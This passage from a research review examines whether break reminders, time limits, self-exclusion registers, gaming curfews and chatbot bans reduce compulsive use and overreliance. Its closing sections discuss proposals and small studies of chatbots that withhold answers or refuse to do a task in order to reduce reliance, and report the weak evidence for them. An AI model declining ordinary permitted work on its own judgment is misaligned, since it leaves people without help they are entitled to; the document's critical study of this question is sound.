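The effect looks much smaller on real gambling sites. One operator introduced a message telling players that they had just played 1,000 slot games. Players stopped at that point in 45 of 4,205 sessions, compared with 5 of 4,220 before the message existed. That is a ninefold increase, but players carried on in about 99% of sessions. In a second field study, players stopped in 0.7% of sessions after a simple message and 1.4% after a fuller one that included advice.

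These figures don't separate a player's first message from their twentieth, so they don't show habituation. But if 1 player in 100 stops at the message, the benefit is so small that a modest loss of attention could wipe out most of it. In an example cited in the 2018 HabitLab paper, email reminders in a health programme succeeded 28% of the time at first but 18% by the fifth reminder.

A message's content also seems to matter. The studies with the largest effects used personal messages, for example telling players they had reached a limit they had set. Generic statements about chance had little effect. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* found mixed evidence across nine studies of generic pop-ups, one of which linked negative messages to more gambling. In another, players who saw warnings while winning made fewer spins, but those who saw them while losing,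 who most need to stop, didn't cut down.

Mark Griffiths, who helped test gambling breaks, co-wrote the 2021 meta-analysis and the two field studies above. His university was receiving research funding from Norsk Tipping.

### How leakage hides in an operator's data

Workarounds are harder to detect than habituation. A company can see use of its product rise when people get used to a prompt, but when they move to a rival, use falls, as it would if the restriction had worked.

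In a hypothetical example, someone uses one chatbot for 60 hours a month and other chatbots for 10. The company that runs the first chatbot then introduces a strict time limit.

| | Hours before | Hours after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted chatbot | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Other chatbots | 10 | 35 | +25 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | −15 |

In the company's data, the person's use fell by 40 hours, or 67%. But 25 of those hours moved elsewhere, so their total use fell by only 15 hours, or 21%. Leakage, the share of the apparent reduction that reappears elsewhere, is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%.

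Even the 15-hour reduction might not mean less harm. If an hour on the other chatbots does 1.6 times as much harm as an hour on the restricted one, the extra 25 hours on them do as much harm as the 40 hours cut from the restricted one would have done. Above that ratio, the restriction increases total harm. This could happen if people move from a company with some safeguards to one with none.

Leakage can also be negative. If a person who stops visiting one site also visits fewer others, the operator's data understate the benefit.

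### An attempt to measure leakage

Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues (2019), in *Conservation of Procrastination*, tested whether people spend more time elsewhere when they meet more obstacles on a site or app. Using HabitLab's browser extension and a new Android version, they randomly set obstacles each week to appear on either every visit or only a fifth of visits. The main analysis covered 1,790 people using the browser version and 782 using the phone version.

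In the browser, frequent obstacles cut time by 8% on a site people had chosen to restrict, and seem to have reduced time on other sites too. The researchers suggest this is because sites like Facebook and Reddit are full of links, so someone who leaves Facebook sooner comes across fewer articles to read.

On phones, they found no significant change in the use of other apps, and concluded that time wasn't simply moving to them. But their figures don't rule out such a shift. The central estimate was that people used other apps about 3.6% more when every visit to a restricted app met an obstacle than when none did, a result just short of statistical significance. People spent far more time on other apps than on restricted ones, so that would be roughly 380 extra seconds a day. Time on the restricted apps fell by 190 to 375 seconds a day, depending on which of the paper's estimates one uses.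 Anything from none to all of that time could therefore have moved to other apps. Some of those apps were useful, so extra time there wasn't necessarily wasted.

The test for leakage between devices was even weaker because it covered only 82 people. Its results are compatible with phone obstacles reducing browser time on restricted sites by a third or increasing it by more than half.

The browser result shows that people who spend less time in one place don't automatically spend more in another. However, HabitLab users chose which sites to restrict and wanted to spend less time on them. They could leave out any site they wanted to keep using, so they had little reason to look for a substitute.

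### Self-excluded gamblers who still gamble

Sweden is a tougher test because its self-exclusion service, Spelpaus, covers nearly the whole legal market. Since January 2019, gamblers have been able to exclude themselves for between one month and a year through one government website. Licensed gambling sites check every login against the register, and the state-owned casinos turn away anyone on it. The exceptions are small, such as bingo halls, low-stakes casino tables in restaurants, and lottery tickets sold in shops.

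*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed 1,505 people in Sweden who had gambled in the year before May 2022. Of these, 135 had used Spelpaus, the national self-exclusion register, at some point, and 65 of them, or 49%, said they had gambled while excluded. In a similar survey in 2020, the figure was 38%. The rise may not mean much, because the earlier survey covered only people who had gambled online at least ten times in a year. By 2022, people had also had two more years to break an exclusion.

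Online casinos were the most common choice, followed by sports betting and lotteries. The paper reports that 82% of those who broke their exclusion had used online casinos, but this percentage seems to be based on only about 49 of the 65 people who did so. Forty people had used them, or about 30% of everyone who had self-excluded. Since licensed online casinos block people on the register, most of the 40 presumably used unlicensed sites. Some of the other breaches may have been as minor as buying a lottery ticket in a shop, which Spelpaus doesn't cover.

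The 49% figure is probably too high as an estimate for everyone who self-excludes. The survey included only people who had gambled in the past year, so it left out Spelpaus's clearest successes, such as people who signed up in 2020 and hadn't gambled since.

Studies of patients are even more likely to overrepresent people who got around self-exclusion, because those whose self-exclusion worked had less reason to go to a clinic. Håkansson and Komzia cite research at a Swedish clinic for gambling disorder, where most patients in 2021 had self-excluded and most of those had continued to gamble, mainly with foreign online operators. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* also found that unregistered sites were the most common way to gamble despite self-exclusion.

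*A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* avoids some of this selection by following people over time. It found that 61% of those who had self-excluded reported gambling at follow-up. The researchers speculate that many had moved to unlicensed sites.

People who get around an exclusion tend to have more serious problems. In the 2022 survey, 89% of those who had broken their exclusion had at least a moderate level of gambling problems, compared with 69% of those who had kept to it. Those who had broken it were also more likely to have mental health problems, and the patient study found a similar pattern. Which came first is unclear, because continued gambling can both cause these problems and result from them. But the pattern is consistent with fixed obstacles failing to stop the people with the strongest urges.

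None of these studies measured how much people gambled while excluded. Someone who used to lose money every night and now loses it twice a month on a foreign site has broken their exclusion but probably still benefited from it.

### Did gaming curfews reduce gaming?

Several Asian governments have limited young people's online gaming. Unlike self-excluded gamblers, most of these players didn't ask for the restriction. China's limits are the strictest. From November 2019, online game companies there had to stop under-18s from playing for more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them between 10 pm and 8 am.

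In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested China's 2019 playtime rule. They used records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to make games, covering seven billion hours of play in China in the 11 weeks before and after the rule took effect. Heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day, six days a week, rose slightly from 0.77% of accounts in a typical week to 0.88%. Several countries without such a rule, including Belgium and Russia, had larger increases over the same period, so the researchers don't think the rule caused the increase in China.

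China tightened the rule in September 2021, limiting minors' play to 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. In a secondary check, Zendle and colleagues compared play before and after this change. They again found no fall in heavy play, which went from 0.44% to 0.59%.

These results are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because the data don't include players' ages. The Chinese company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If they also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data and all stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Ordinary week-to-week changes were much larger. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a change as meaningful only if the odds of heavy play doubled or, equivalently, halved. Unless minors were a much larger share of heavy players,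 the study would probably not have detected a change even if all of them had stopped.

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that rising use among adults could have hidden a fall among minors, but they think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. They also followed 10,000 individual accounts, which became somewhat more likely to show heavy play after the rule. However, they included only accounts active in all 22 weeks, which leaves out any teenager who stopped playing because of the rule.

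Workarounds could explain a lack of effect. Minors might have borrowed an adult's account, made it look as though they were abroad, or moved to games whose makers didn't enforce the rule. The last is quite plausible because Unity's data mostly cover small developers, who may lack the means to check ages. If players moved from large companies' games to small developers' games, the data would show more play even if total play had fallen. But the study didn't observe any of these workarounds directly, and people opened slightly fewer new accounts after the rule than before it.

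From 2011 to 2021, a narrower rule in South Korea barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis that suggested the country's restrictions didn't reduce playing time. The analysis relied on players' own reports, which are often inaccurate. Total playing time is also a poor test of a night-time ban, since a child who plays from 8 to 9 pm instead of from midnight to 1 am plays just as long but may get more sleep.

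### What slows the erosion?

Varying a prompt helps when people have stopped noticing it. The security warnings and HabitLab's rotating obstacles both support this, and changing the warnings' appearance was enough. Showing a prompt less often may also help, since attention partly recovers after a break. In the 2021 HabitLab research, people were less likely to uninstall the tool when they were asked about difficulty on a quarter of visits rather than on every visit. Some gambling researchers now build in variation from the start. The trial planned in *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* will show players up to four different messages in random order.

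Variation does little to prevent workarounds, which become harder when a restriction covers every provider. Before services like Spelpaus, gamblers usually had to self-exclude from each operator separately and could still gamble with any they missed. With a single register, the main remaining workaround is to use unlicensed sites. The Swedish authorities try to reduce this by blocking payments and displaying warnings, and gamblers can install filters on their own devices. According to the patient study, a filter probably could not catch every illegal site without blocking legitimate ones, and state censorship of websites would raise objections about free speech.

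Chatbots have no such register. A company can restrict only its own product, and users who dislike the restriction can leave for another. A limit set on a phone can cover several chatbots, but only if the user includes them all and doesn't switch to a laptop.

People who consent to a restriction have less reason to look for a way around it. HabitLab users who understood why the obstacles kept changing were more likely to keep them, and people who chose which sites to restrict didn't simply move to other sites in the browser. But people can withdraw their consent, as HabitLab's long-term users did at visit after visit. Consent probably lasts longer if loosening a restriction takes time, as changing a daily limit did in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A HabitLab user who had to choose today how strict the tool would be tomorrow might well pick the harder setting, since they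 kept intending to.

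## What have break reminders, time limits and bans done to chatbot use?

Chatbot companies now show people reminders during long sessions, in some places because the law requires it. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of them, so it is unclear whether they shorten sessions, let alone reduce dependence or harm. There is a little more evidence about people who lose access to a chatbot altogether. Some find a way back to it or switch to another, and others put off tasks until it returns.

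### Which reminders are in force?

OpenAI announced break reminders for ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, according to VICE's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check* (2025). One version reads "is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. In the announcement, quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, OpenAI describes the trigger only as "long sessions" and promises to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear.

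Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user, are more specific about timing.

| Measure | In force since | Who must get the message | When | What the message has to convey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Every user of an AI companion | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours in a continuing interaction | The user is not communicating with a human |
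| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Every user of a service that offers sustained emotional interaction | Every two hours of continuous use | Keep an eye on the time |

None of these messages has to stop users from continuing. The New York rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a statement about what the user is talking to but doesn't mention breaks. A user could fully accept that statement and still chat all night. California's rule does require a reminder to take a break, and companies must turn it on by default, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

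New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while in California a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). California will also require annual reports from July 2027, which will cover suicide and self-harm, including how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, but not whether teenagers took breaks.

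MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. Oregon copied California's three-hour break reminder for minors, while Washington requires an hourly notice for minors that doesn't have to suggest a break (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Either interval would be hard to justify from the research on gambling or phones, and lawmakers seem to have chosen them without testing alternatives.

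In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 more laws on children and technology. They include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the laws will work, a question raised in the full headline of *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026), from the local news outlet LAist.

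Some companies offer tools that no law requires. Anthropic lets users of its chatbot Claude set a daily amount of time after which a reminder appears, and "quiet hours" when the app adds a little friction. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, people can always continue past both. This makes them weak commitment devices, but users choose them in advance, and the settings apply across the web, desktop and phone versions. Apple may be planning something similar for Siri. Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may actively encourage users to take a break from it* (2026) describes code in a test version of iOS 27 for a message that suggests a break after some hours and tells users that Siri "will be here when you're ready to continue".

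### Did China keep its two-hour prompt?

Article 17 of China's December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI services would have required companies to tell people to pause after more than two hours of continuous use (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 18 of the final version keeps the two-hour interval but only requires a reminder to pay attention to the time, according to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

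The final wording makes it clearer that the reminder has to repeat every two hours, so someone who talks to a companion for five hours should get two. Companies can show the reminder as a pop-up or have the chatbot give it in conversation.

Summaries of China's rules differ on who gets the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation of the rules, anyone who uses the service for two hours gets the reminder, and users who seem overly dependent get a different pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) also lists the two as separate requirements.

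Other parts of the Chinese rules could matter more than the timer. They bar companies from flattering users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and those under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service.

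The rules exclude work assistants and study tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. They therefore don't cover a student who has a chatbot write every essay, and the New York and California laws probably don't either. These laws address emotional dependence and, to some extent, compulsive use, but do little about overreliance.

### Who never sees the reminder?

A session timer can miss people who use a chatbot often but briefly. If one person opens a companion app 20 times a day for ten minutes and another opens it once for three hours and ten minutes, the first spends more time on the app. But if each visit counts as a new session, only the second reaches the three-hour mark. A delay before the app opens, like the one the Danish teenagers had, would delay the first person 20 times a day and the second person once.

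One study suggests that frequent use is a better sign of a problem than long sessions. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a general-purpose chatbot at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots typically used one several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Their use had also grown more over time. Typical session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups, and Milton and colleagues contrast this with laws that treat long sessions as the warning sign.

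Two limits of the study weaken this finding as evidence against the laws. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship-related reasons, such as talking to favourite characters, so the study provides little evidence about the companion users whom lawmakers had in mind. The researchers also counted a difference between the groups only if it was both statistically significant and large, so they would not have counted a moderate difference in session length.

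There is also some circularity, because constant use was one of the main things participants described when they explained what dependence meant to them. People who define dependence that way will naturally call themselves dependent if they use a chatbot all the time. The 74 mostly disagreed with statements from existing dependence questionnaires, such as feeling upset without a chatbot, and described something closer to overreliance. One participant had AI do their schoolwork and felt they had learned less as a result.

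Still, if dependence of this kind shows up as frequent visits, OpenAI's reminders target the wrong behaviour. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits, not session length. On that measure, a user who takes the suggested break and comes back an hour later counts as a success, the same as a satisfied customer with a new question. Anthropic's reminder is at least based on total use over the day, so it would reach someone who makes 20 short visits.

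A timed reminder can also miss users whose age the company has wrong. California requires the reminder only when the company actually knows that a user is a minor, so a 15-year-old who enters a false date of birth may never see it. Oregon's rule also covers users the company has reason to believe are minors. It can also be unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion under California's law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

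### Does cutting use cut dependence?

At best, a break reminder reduces use. The best-known evidence linking use to dependence comes from Fang and colleagues' four-week trial with 981 people, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They also reported more problematic use and socialised less with other people.

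This randomised trial found a correlation between heavy use and dependence, but it doesn't show that cutting someone's use would make them less dependent, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a short daily minimum. The researchers instead randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. None of these assignments had a significant effect on the outcomes.

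Long conversations and dependence could be correlated for several reasons. Long conversations might make people dependent, people who are becoming dependent might start having longer conversations, or a bad month, such as one after a break-up, might cause both. Measuring how dependent people were at the start of a study helps only a little, because the break-up could happen in week two. If the bad month is the cause, a time limit would cut off the conversations without relieving the loneliness.

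Voluntary gambling limits have the same selection problem. To test whether using a chatbot less reduces dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use one less, as Allcott and colleagues did with phones. Scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire fell in that experiment, so a similar result for compulsive chatbot use is plausible. But a phone questionnaire is little help in understanding how someone feels about a companion chatbot they consider a partner.

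Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average. Even the heavier users fell far short of the two or three hours that would set off a timer. A relationship between use and dependence at that level might be stronger, weaker or absent among people who talk to a companion chatbot all evening.

Being assigned to talk to one version of ChatGPT rather than another for a month made no detectable difference to the average participant. But with about 109 people in each of the nine groups, the trial could have missed small effects, or larger ones confined to a few vulnerable people. It also did not test break reminders.

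### Could "not human" reminders backfire?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use technology for their health, argue that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could hurt the people they are meant to protect. Most users of companion chatbots already know this. Some find it appealing because a machine won't judge them or pass on their secrets, so a reminder may make them confide more.

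They think the greater danger is to isolated users. If a chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel supported, a message stressing that nobody is really there could make them feel more alone. New York's rule makes this a little worse because the notice depends on elapsed time. A person who has talked about a bereavement for three hours gets the same statement, possibly at the worst moment, as someone three hours into a detective story.

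Supporters of the reminder laws accept that users know they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, said that people know this but gradually start to treat the chatbot like a human and react accordingly. In his view, the reminder interrupts that process before people become attached. The Future of Privacy Forum says legislators also aim to prevent deception and to curb excessive engagement, especially by minors.

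Both sides could be right about different people. An interruption might slow someone who is starting to form a relationship with a character, but hurt someone who has depended on that character for two years. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo had earlier worked on a study of Replika users, some of whom felt that the app had needs and emotions they had to look after. A reminder could relieve these users of a burden, or they could take it as an insult to someone they love.

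Neither side has a trial of the notices to support it. Bores's argument depends on people continuing to take in the message, but research on security warnings suggests that they may stop noticing identical wording they see every day. This would weaken the benefit he hopes for, though it would presumably also reduce the harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. A gentler alternative for isolated users would be to suggest a break or another person to talk to without commenting on what the chatbot is.

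### Character.AI shuts out under-18s

On 29 October 2025, the role-play and companion service Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. It was facing lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had died or come to harm. Until the ban took effect, the company limited these users to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower that limit over the following weeks. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

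Journalists at the time reported that teenagers' reactions ranged from grief to relief. TechCrunch quoted one user who was furious about the ban but also happy, because it might end their addiction. That user fits the definition of compulsive use fairly well, and the ban stopped them from using the app when they could not stop themselves. Others had used the app to cope with loneliness, and lost it with less than a month's notice.

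There seem to be no public figures on how much time teenagers spent with chatbots before and after either the two-hour limit or the ban. The company could say how many accounts it restricted, but it can't tell from its own logs whether those teenagers went to bed earlier, opened a rival companion app or made a new account with an older birth date. Finding that out would take data from teenagers' phones, like the data the Danish researchers collected.

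The two-hour limit might have been more informative than the ban because it would have cut off only the longest sessions, but it lasted under four weeks and kept shrinking. Teenagers also knew they were about to lose access, and some may have used the service more than usual to say goodbye.

### Companion services close in China

Many adults in China lost their AI partners, even though the country's rules allow adults to have them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, shut down companion services around the time the rules took effect, according to *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. One user, 24-year-old Li Linlin, cried for days and never got to say goodbye to her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years.

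The fines are unlikely to explain the closures, since they top out at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has come to serious harm. The companies may have worried more that regulators could order them to stop a service, or that it was unclear exactly when a charming companion starts "inducing" dependence. Newsom had a similar concern in October 2025, when he vetoed a stricter California bill on companion chatbots for minors because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban".

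Some users immediately tried to recreate their partners by uploading old chat histories to other apps, and ByteDance directed customers to another of its apps, for building AI characters and stories. Li said that didn't help because it wasn't the same. This suggests that emotional dependence makes it harder to get around a restriction by switching apps, which takes only a minute for someone who will use any chatbot. People attached to a particular companion may also suffer more from losing it, because they can't easily replace it.

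Other users uninstalled the apps in protest, or urged people to complain to the authorities and the companies, which looks like reactance. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old who was not strongly attached to AI, recalled relying on it when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Someone in her position might need an AI companion only until they make friends, and closing it early would remove the support without preventing any dependence.

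These accounts come from a handful of people, and reporters can find upset users more easily than indifferent ones. They show that abrupt closures can cause real distress, but not how common it was, how long it lasted, or whether people like Li spent more time with others a few months later. The closures also make the two-hour reminder harder to evaluate, because many of the heaviest users no longer have the service that would have shown it to them.

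### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT provides the best behavioural data on a whole country losing access to a chatbot, though the authorities were concerned about privacy rather than compulsive use. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying that the company had no legal basis for doing so and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April.

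The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used hourly records for more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to compare the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, internet search and traffic data pointed to a rise in the use of tools that bypass online censorship, such as Tor.

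The most obvious explanation is that programmers were briefly stuck without ChatGPT and then found a way back to it. It's also possible that some lost two days to setting up workarounds or talking about the ban, and would have managed without the chatbot. GitHub records cover code but not chatbot use, so they don't show how many of those who recovered were using ChatGPT again.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky later analysed more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the block, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced slightly more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. If that holds up, the beginners may have been relying on ChatGPT in ways that slowed them down, which would slightly support taking it away from people who overrely on it. But the models of early 2023 were far weaker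 than today's, so a beginner who lost access now would probably give up much more useful help.

A block on one chatbot in one country is also easy to evade. It resembles self-exclusion from one gambling site more than Sweden's national register, but Italian users had not asked to be blocked and had good reason to look for a way around it.

### Four days without a chatbot at work

In a small diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots such as ChatGPT for four consecutive working days. The ten whose diaries they analysed included students, a developer, a DJ and an English teacher, and seven of them normally used a chatbot more than 15 times a day. Participants wrote an entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Anyone who found it hard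 to abstain could install a browser extension that blocked the sites.

Participants found the four days frustrating. Searching the web felt laborious, and several accepted lower standards in their work. One, who usually had ChatGPT revise English emails to a professor, decided that imperfect English was good enough. Some asked other people for help, which they had avoided for fear of being a nuisance, and two found that help more useful than a chatbot's.

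Some of the use was only postponed. One participant put tasks off and planned to start them after the study ended. A log of only those four days would show a complete stop but leave out any surge the following week.

The result on overreliance was more encouraging. People understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and they felt that the result was theirs. Having less time also made them decide which skills were central to their job. One graduate student decided that coding was not central and that they didn't need to learn it. This is a reasonable choice for a researcher, and continuing to delegate coding may not be overreliance in this case.

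Others became more aware of their dependence without wanting to change it. One student said they would not have joined the study if they'd had a coding assignment that week, because they couldn't do it without ChatGPT and had little desire to learn. Someone like this can't learn to code during a four-day break, and may see no reason to learn when colleagues and professors expect them to use AI.

Oh and colleagues did not measure whether anyone used chatbots less afterwards. They selected ten people who relied on AI as a tool, and left emotional dependence out of the study. The participants felt mild discomfort, which they compared to living without a dishwasher or a car, but this does not show how someone like Li would cope. All ten had agreed to stop, were paid about $48, and knew they would have their chatbots back after four days.

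## Does an AI that declines to do the task reduce reliance on it?

A chatbot that gives hints or asks questions can get people to do more of a task themselves. In a large school trial, a chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm that an ordinary chatbot did to students' learning. But these experiments didn't measure whether people used AI less afterwards, so the claim that refusals reduce reliance is still mostly a prediction.

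Lower reliance could mean several things. A student might write more of an essay themselves while the chatbot is open, do better in an exam without it, or stop opening it for work they can manage alone. Most of the evidence so far is about the first two, but supporters of more demanding AI also hope to change people's habits.

### The argument for a less obliging AI

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI safety research has neglected addiction and deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people stop practising. They say companies train assistants to solve tasks immediately, which leaves users little to do except edit prompts and perhaps check the result.

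They propose "critical AI feedback", where the assistant occasionally asks the user to fill in a step, check a fact or narrow down the request. To demonstrate this, they added a paragraph of instructions to the chatbot DeepSeek V3.2 and asked for a recipe. The standard version immediately gave a long answer, while the modified one asked questions that might prompt someone to check the fridge. Developers could also reward this behaviour during training.

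An assistant that declines to do the task would take more effort to use and flatter people less. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that people might then avoid it when they don't need it, trust their own skills more, or look for help elsewhere. They say these effects still need testing, and their demonstration involved no users. People who look elsewhere might ask a friend who can cook, but they might also switch to a chatbot that gives them the recipe.

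They don't propose outright refusals. They suggest that the assistant could recommend a break to people who are already dependent, but they expect many to ignore this, as people ignore warnings on tobacco and betting products. They therefore also want enforced quotas that shut the system down. Chatbot companies already impose usage limits on free plans, but they do it to save money. Studying those limits could show what people do when a chatbot stops answering, although these users can also pay to continue.

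*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with mentors. If a student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems, a good mentor eventually realises that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and talks to the student about it. Chatbots rarely hold back help for this reason. However, a mentor usually knows what the student is trying to learn, while a chatbot may get the same request from a computing student or from a biologist who needs one script and has no reason to learn programming.

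### Six obstacles and a plain chatbot

The most direct test of a refusing chatbot is a small study, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026). Its 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on questions such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They wrote one with a plain chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six chatbots that had an obstacle built in. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

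After each paragraph, participants rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Later in the same session, after an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, they tried to reproduce each paragraph from memory. The researchers scored recall from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

Except for frustration, each version's figure in the table is the plain chatbot's average plus that version's average difference from it. Frustration is the increase over the plain chatbot's score on a standard workload questionnaire.

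| Version | How it worked | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) | Minutes taken | Added frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Answered as usual | 2.00 | 0.38 | 3.2 | – |
| No AI | The person wrote alone | 4.71 | 0.88 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Elenchus | Gave no answers, only questions | 4.25 | 0.78 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Think Multiplier | Required at least 20 words and replied with about half as many as the user wrote | 3.92 | 0.61 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
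| Less is More | Replied with one sentence at a time | 3.38 | 0.59 | 5.2–5.4 | 5.8 |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time and blocked copying | 3.21 | 0.67 | 5.2–5.4 | 7.5 |
| User Echo | Asked for the user's own attempt before replying | 3.04 | 0.45 | 5.2–5.4 | 2.3 |
| Hold Reveal | Showed the reply only while the user held down four keys | 3.00 | 0.61 | 5.2–5.4 | 5.7 |

Elenchus comes closest to an AI that declines the task. Compared with the plain chatbot, it raised ownership by 2.25 points and recall by 0.40, the largest gains among the six obstacles. It also nearly doubled the time spent on the task, adding 2.96 minutes to the plain chatbot's 3.15.

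But on average, participants felt even more ownership and had even better recall when they wrote without a chatbot than when they used Elenchus. They were also much less frustrated and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Writing with any of the six obstacles took longer than writing without a chatbot.

This isn't very surprising, since Elenchus supplied no text and people had to write the paragraph themselves. Recalling a paragraph later in the session is a good sign that someone wrote it or at least thought about it, but it doesn't show that they became a better writer or would manage without AI a week later. If the aim is only to have people write their own paragraph, writing without a chatbot seems quicker than using Elenchus.

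The questions may have improved the arguments, which would justify some of the extra time, but Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs. Participants' ratings of their own performance didn't differ significantly between the chatbots. One participant said that Elenchus gave useful directions for thinking. Another already knew what they wanted to argue and needed facts to support it, so more questions got in the way.

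### Did people use the refusing chatbot less?

Participants sent Elenchus an average of 3.42 messages per task, compared with 2.13 for the plain chatbot. They sent Less is More 6.04, because many asked for a thesis, then a claim, then an example, and so on. A company that measured engagement by counting messages might conclude that these obstacles had increased it.

People who send a chatbot more messages don't necessarily rely on it more. Someone who answers three questions from the chatbot and then writes their own paragraph has delegated less than someone who sends one message and copies the reply. Time-based measures of compulsive use don't necessarily show reliance either. An assistant designed to reduce overreliance could keep people in conversation for longer, which wouldn't help someone whose problem is that they can't stop chatting.

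People didn't send more messages to the two versions that made replies awkward to read, Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal, than to the plain chatbot. Some participants asked for shorter answers, and one gave up on the chatbot's text and wrote the paragraph alone. Chen and Gero suggest that this kind of obstacle may discourage unnecessary use, while obstacles that involve people in the writing may be better when they need help. They say they wanted to keep users involved in the task, not to discourage chatbot use for its own sake.

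User Echo required people to think first but then gave them a fairly complete reply. It was the least frustrating obstacle, but the improvement in recall was small and not statistically significant. People may have contributed an idea and then let the chatbot write the paragraph, so initial effort may not be enough if the rest of the task is as easy as before.

Some people also got round the rules. Think Multiplier required longer messages and checked for repetition, but one participant padded ordinary requests with long strings of single letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back in as their own input. They did this even though they were being recorded and received a $30 gift card for taking part.

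Chen and Gero found that an AI's refusal to answer changes who writes a paragraph. They did not measure whether anyone used AI less after the session, so their study can't show that refusing reduces dependence.

### What withholding answers did for students

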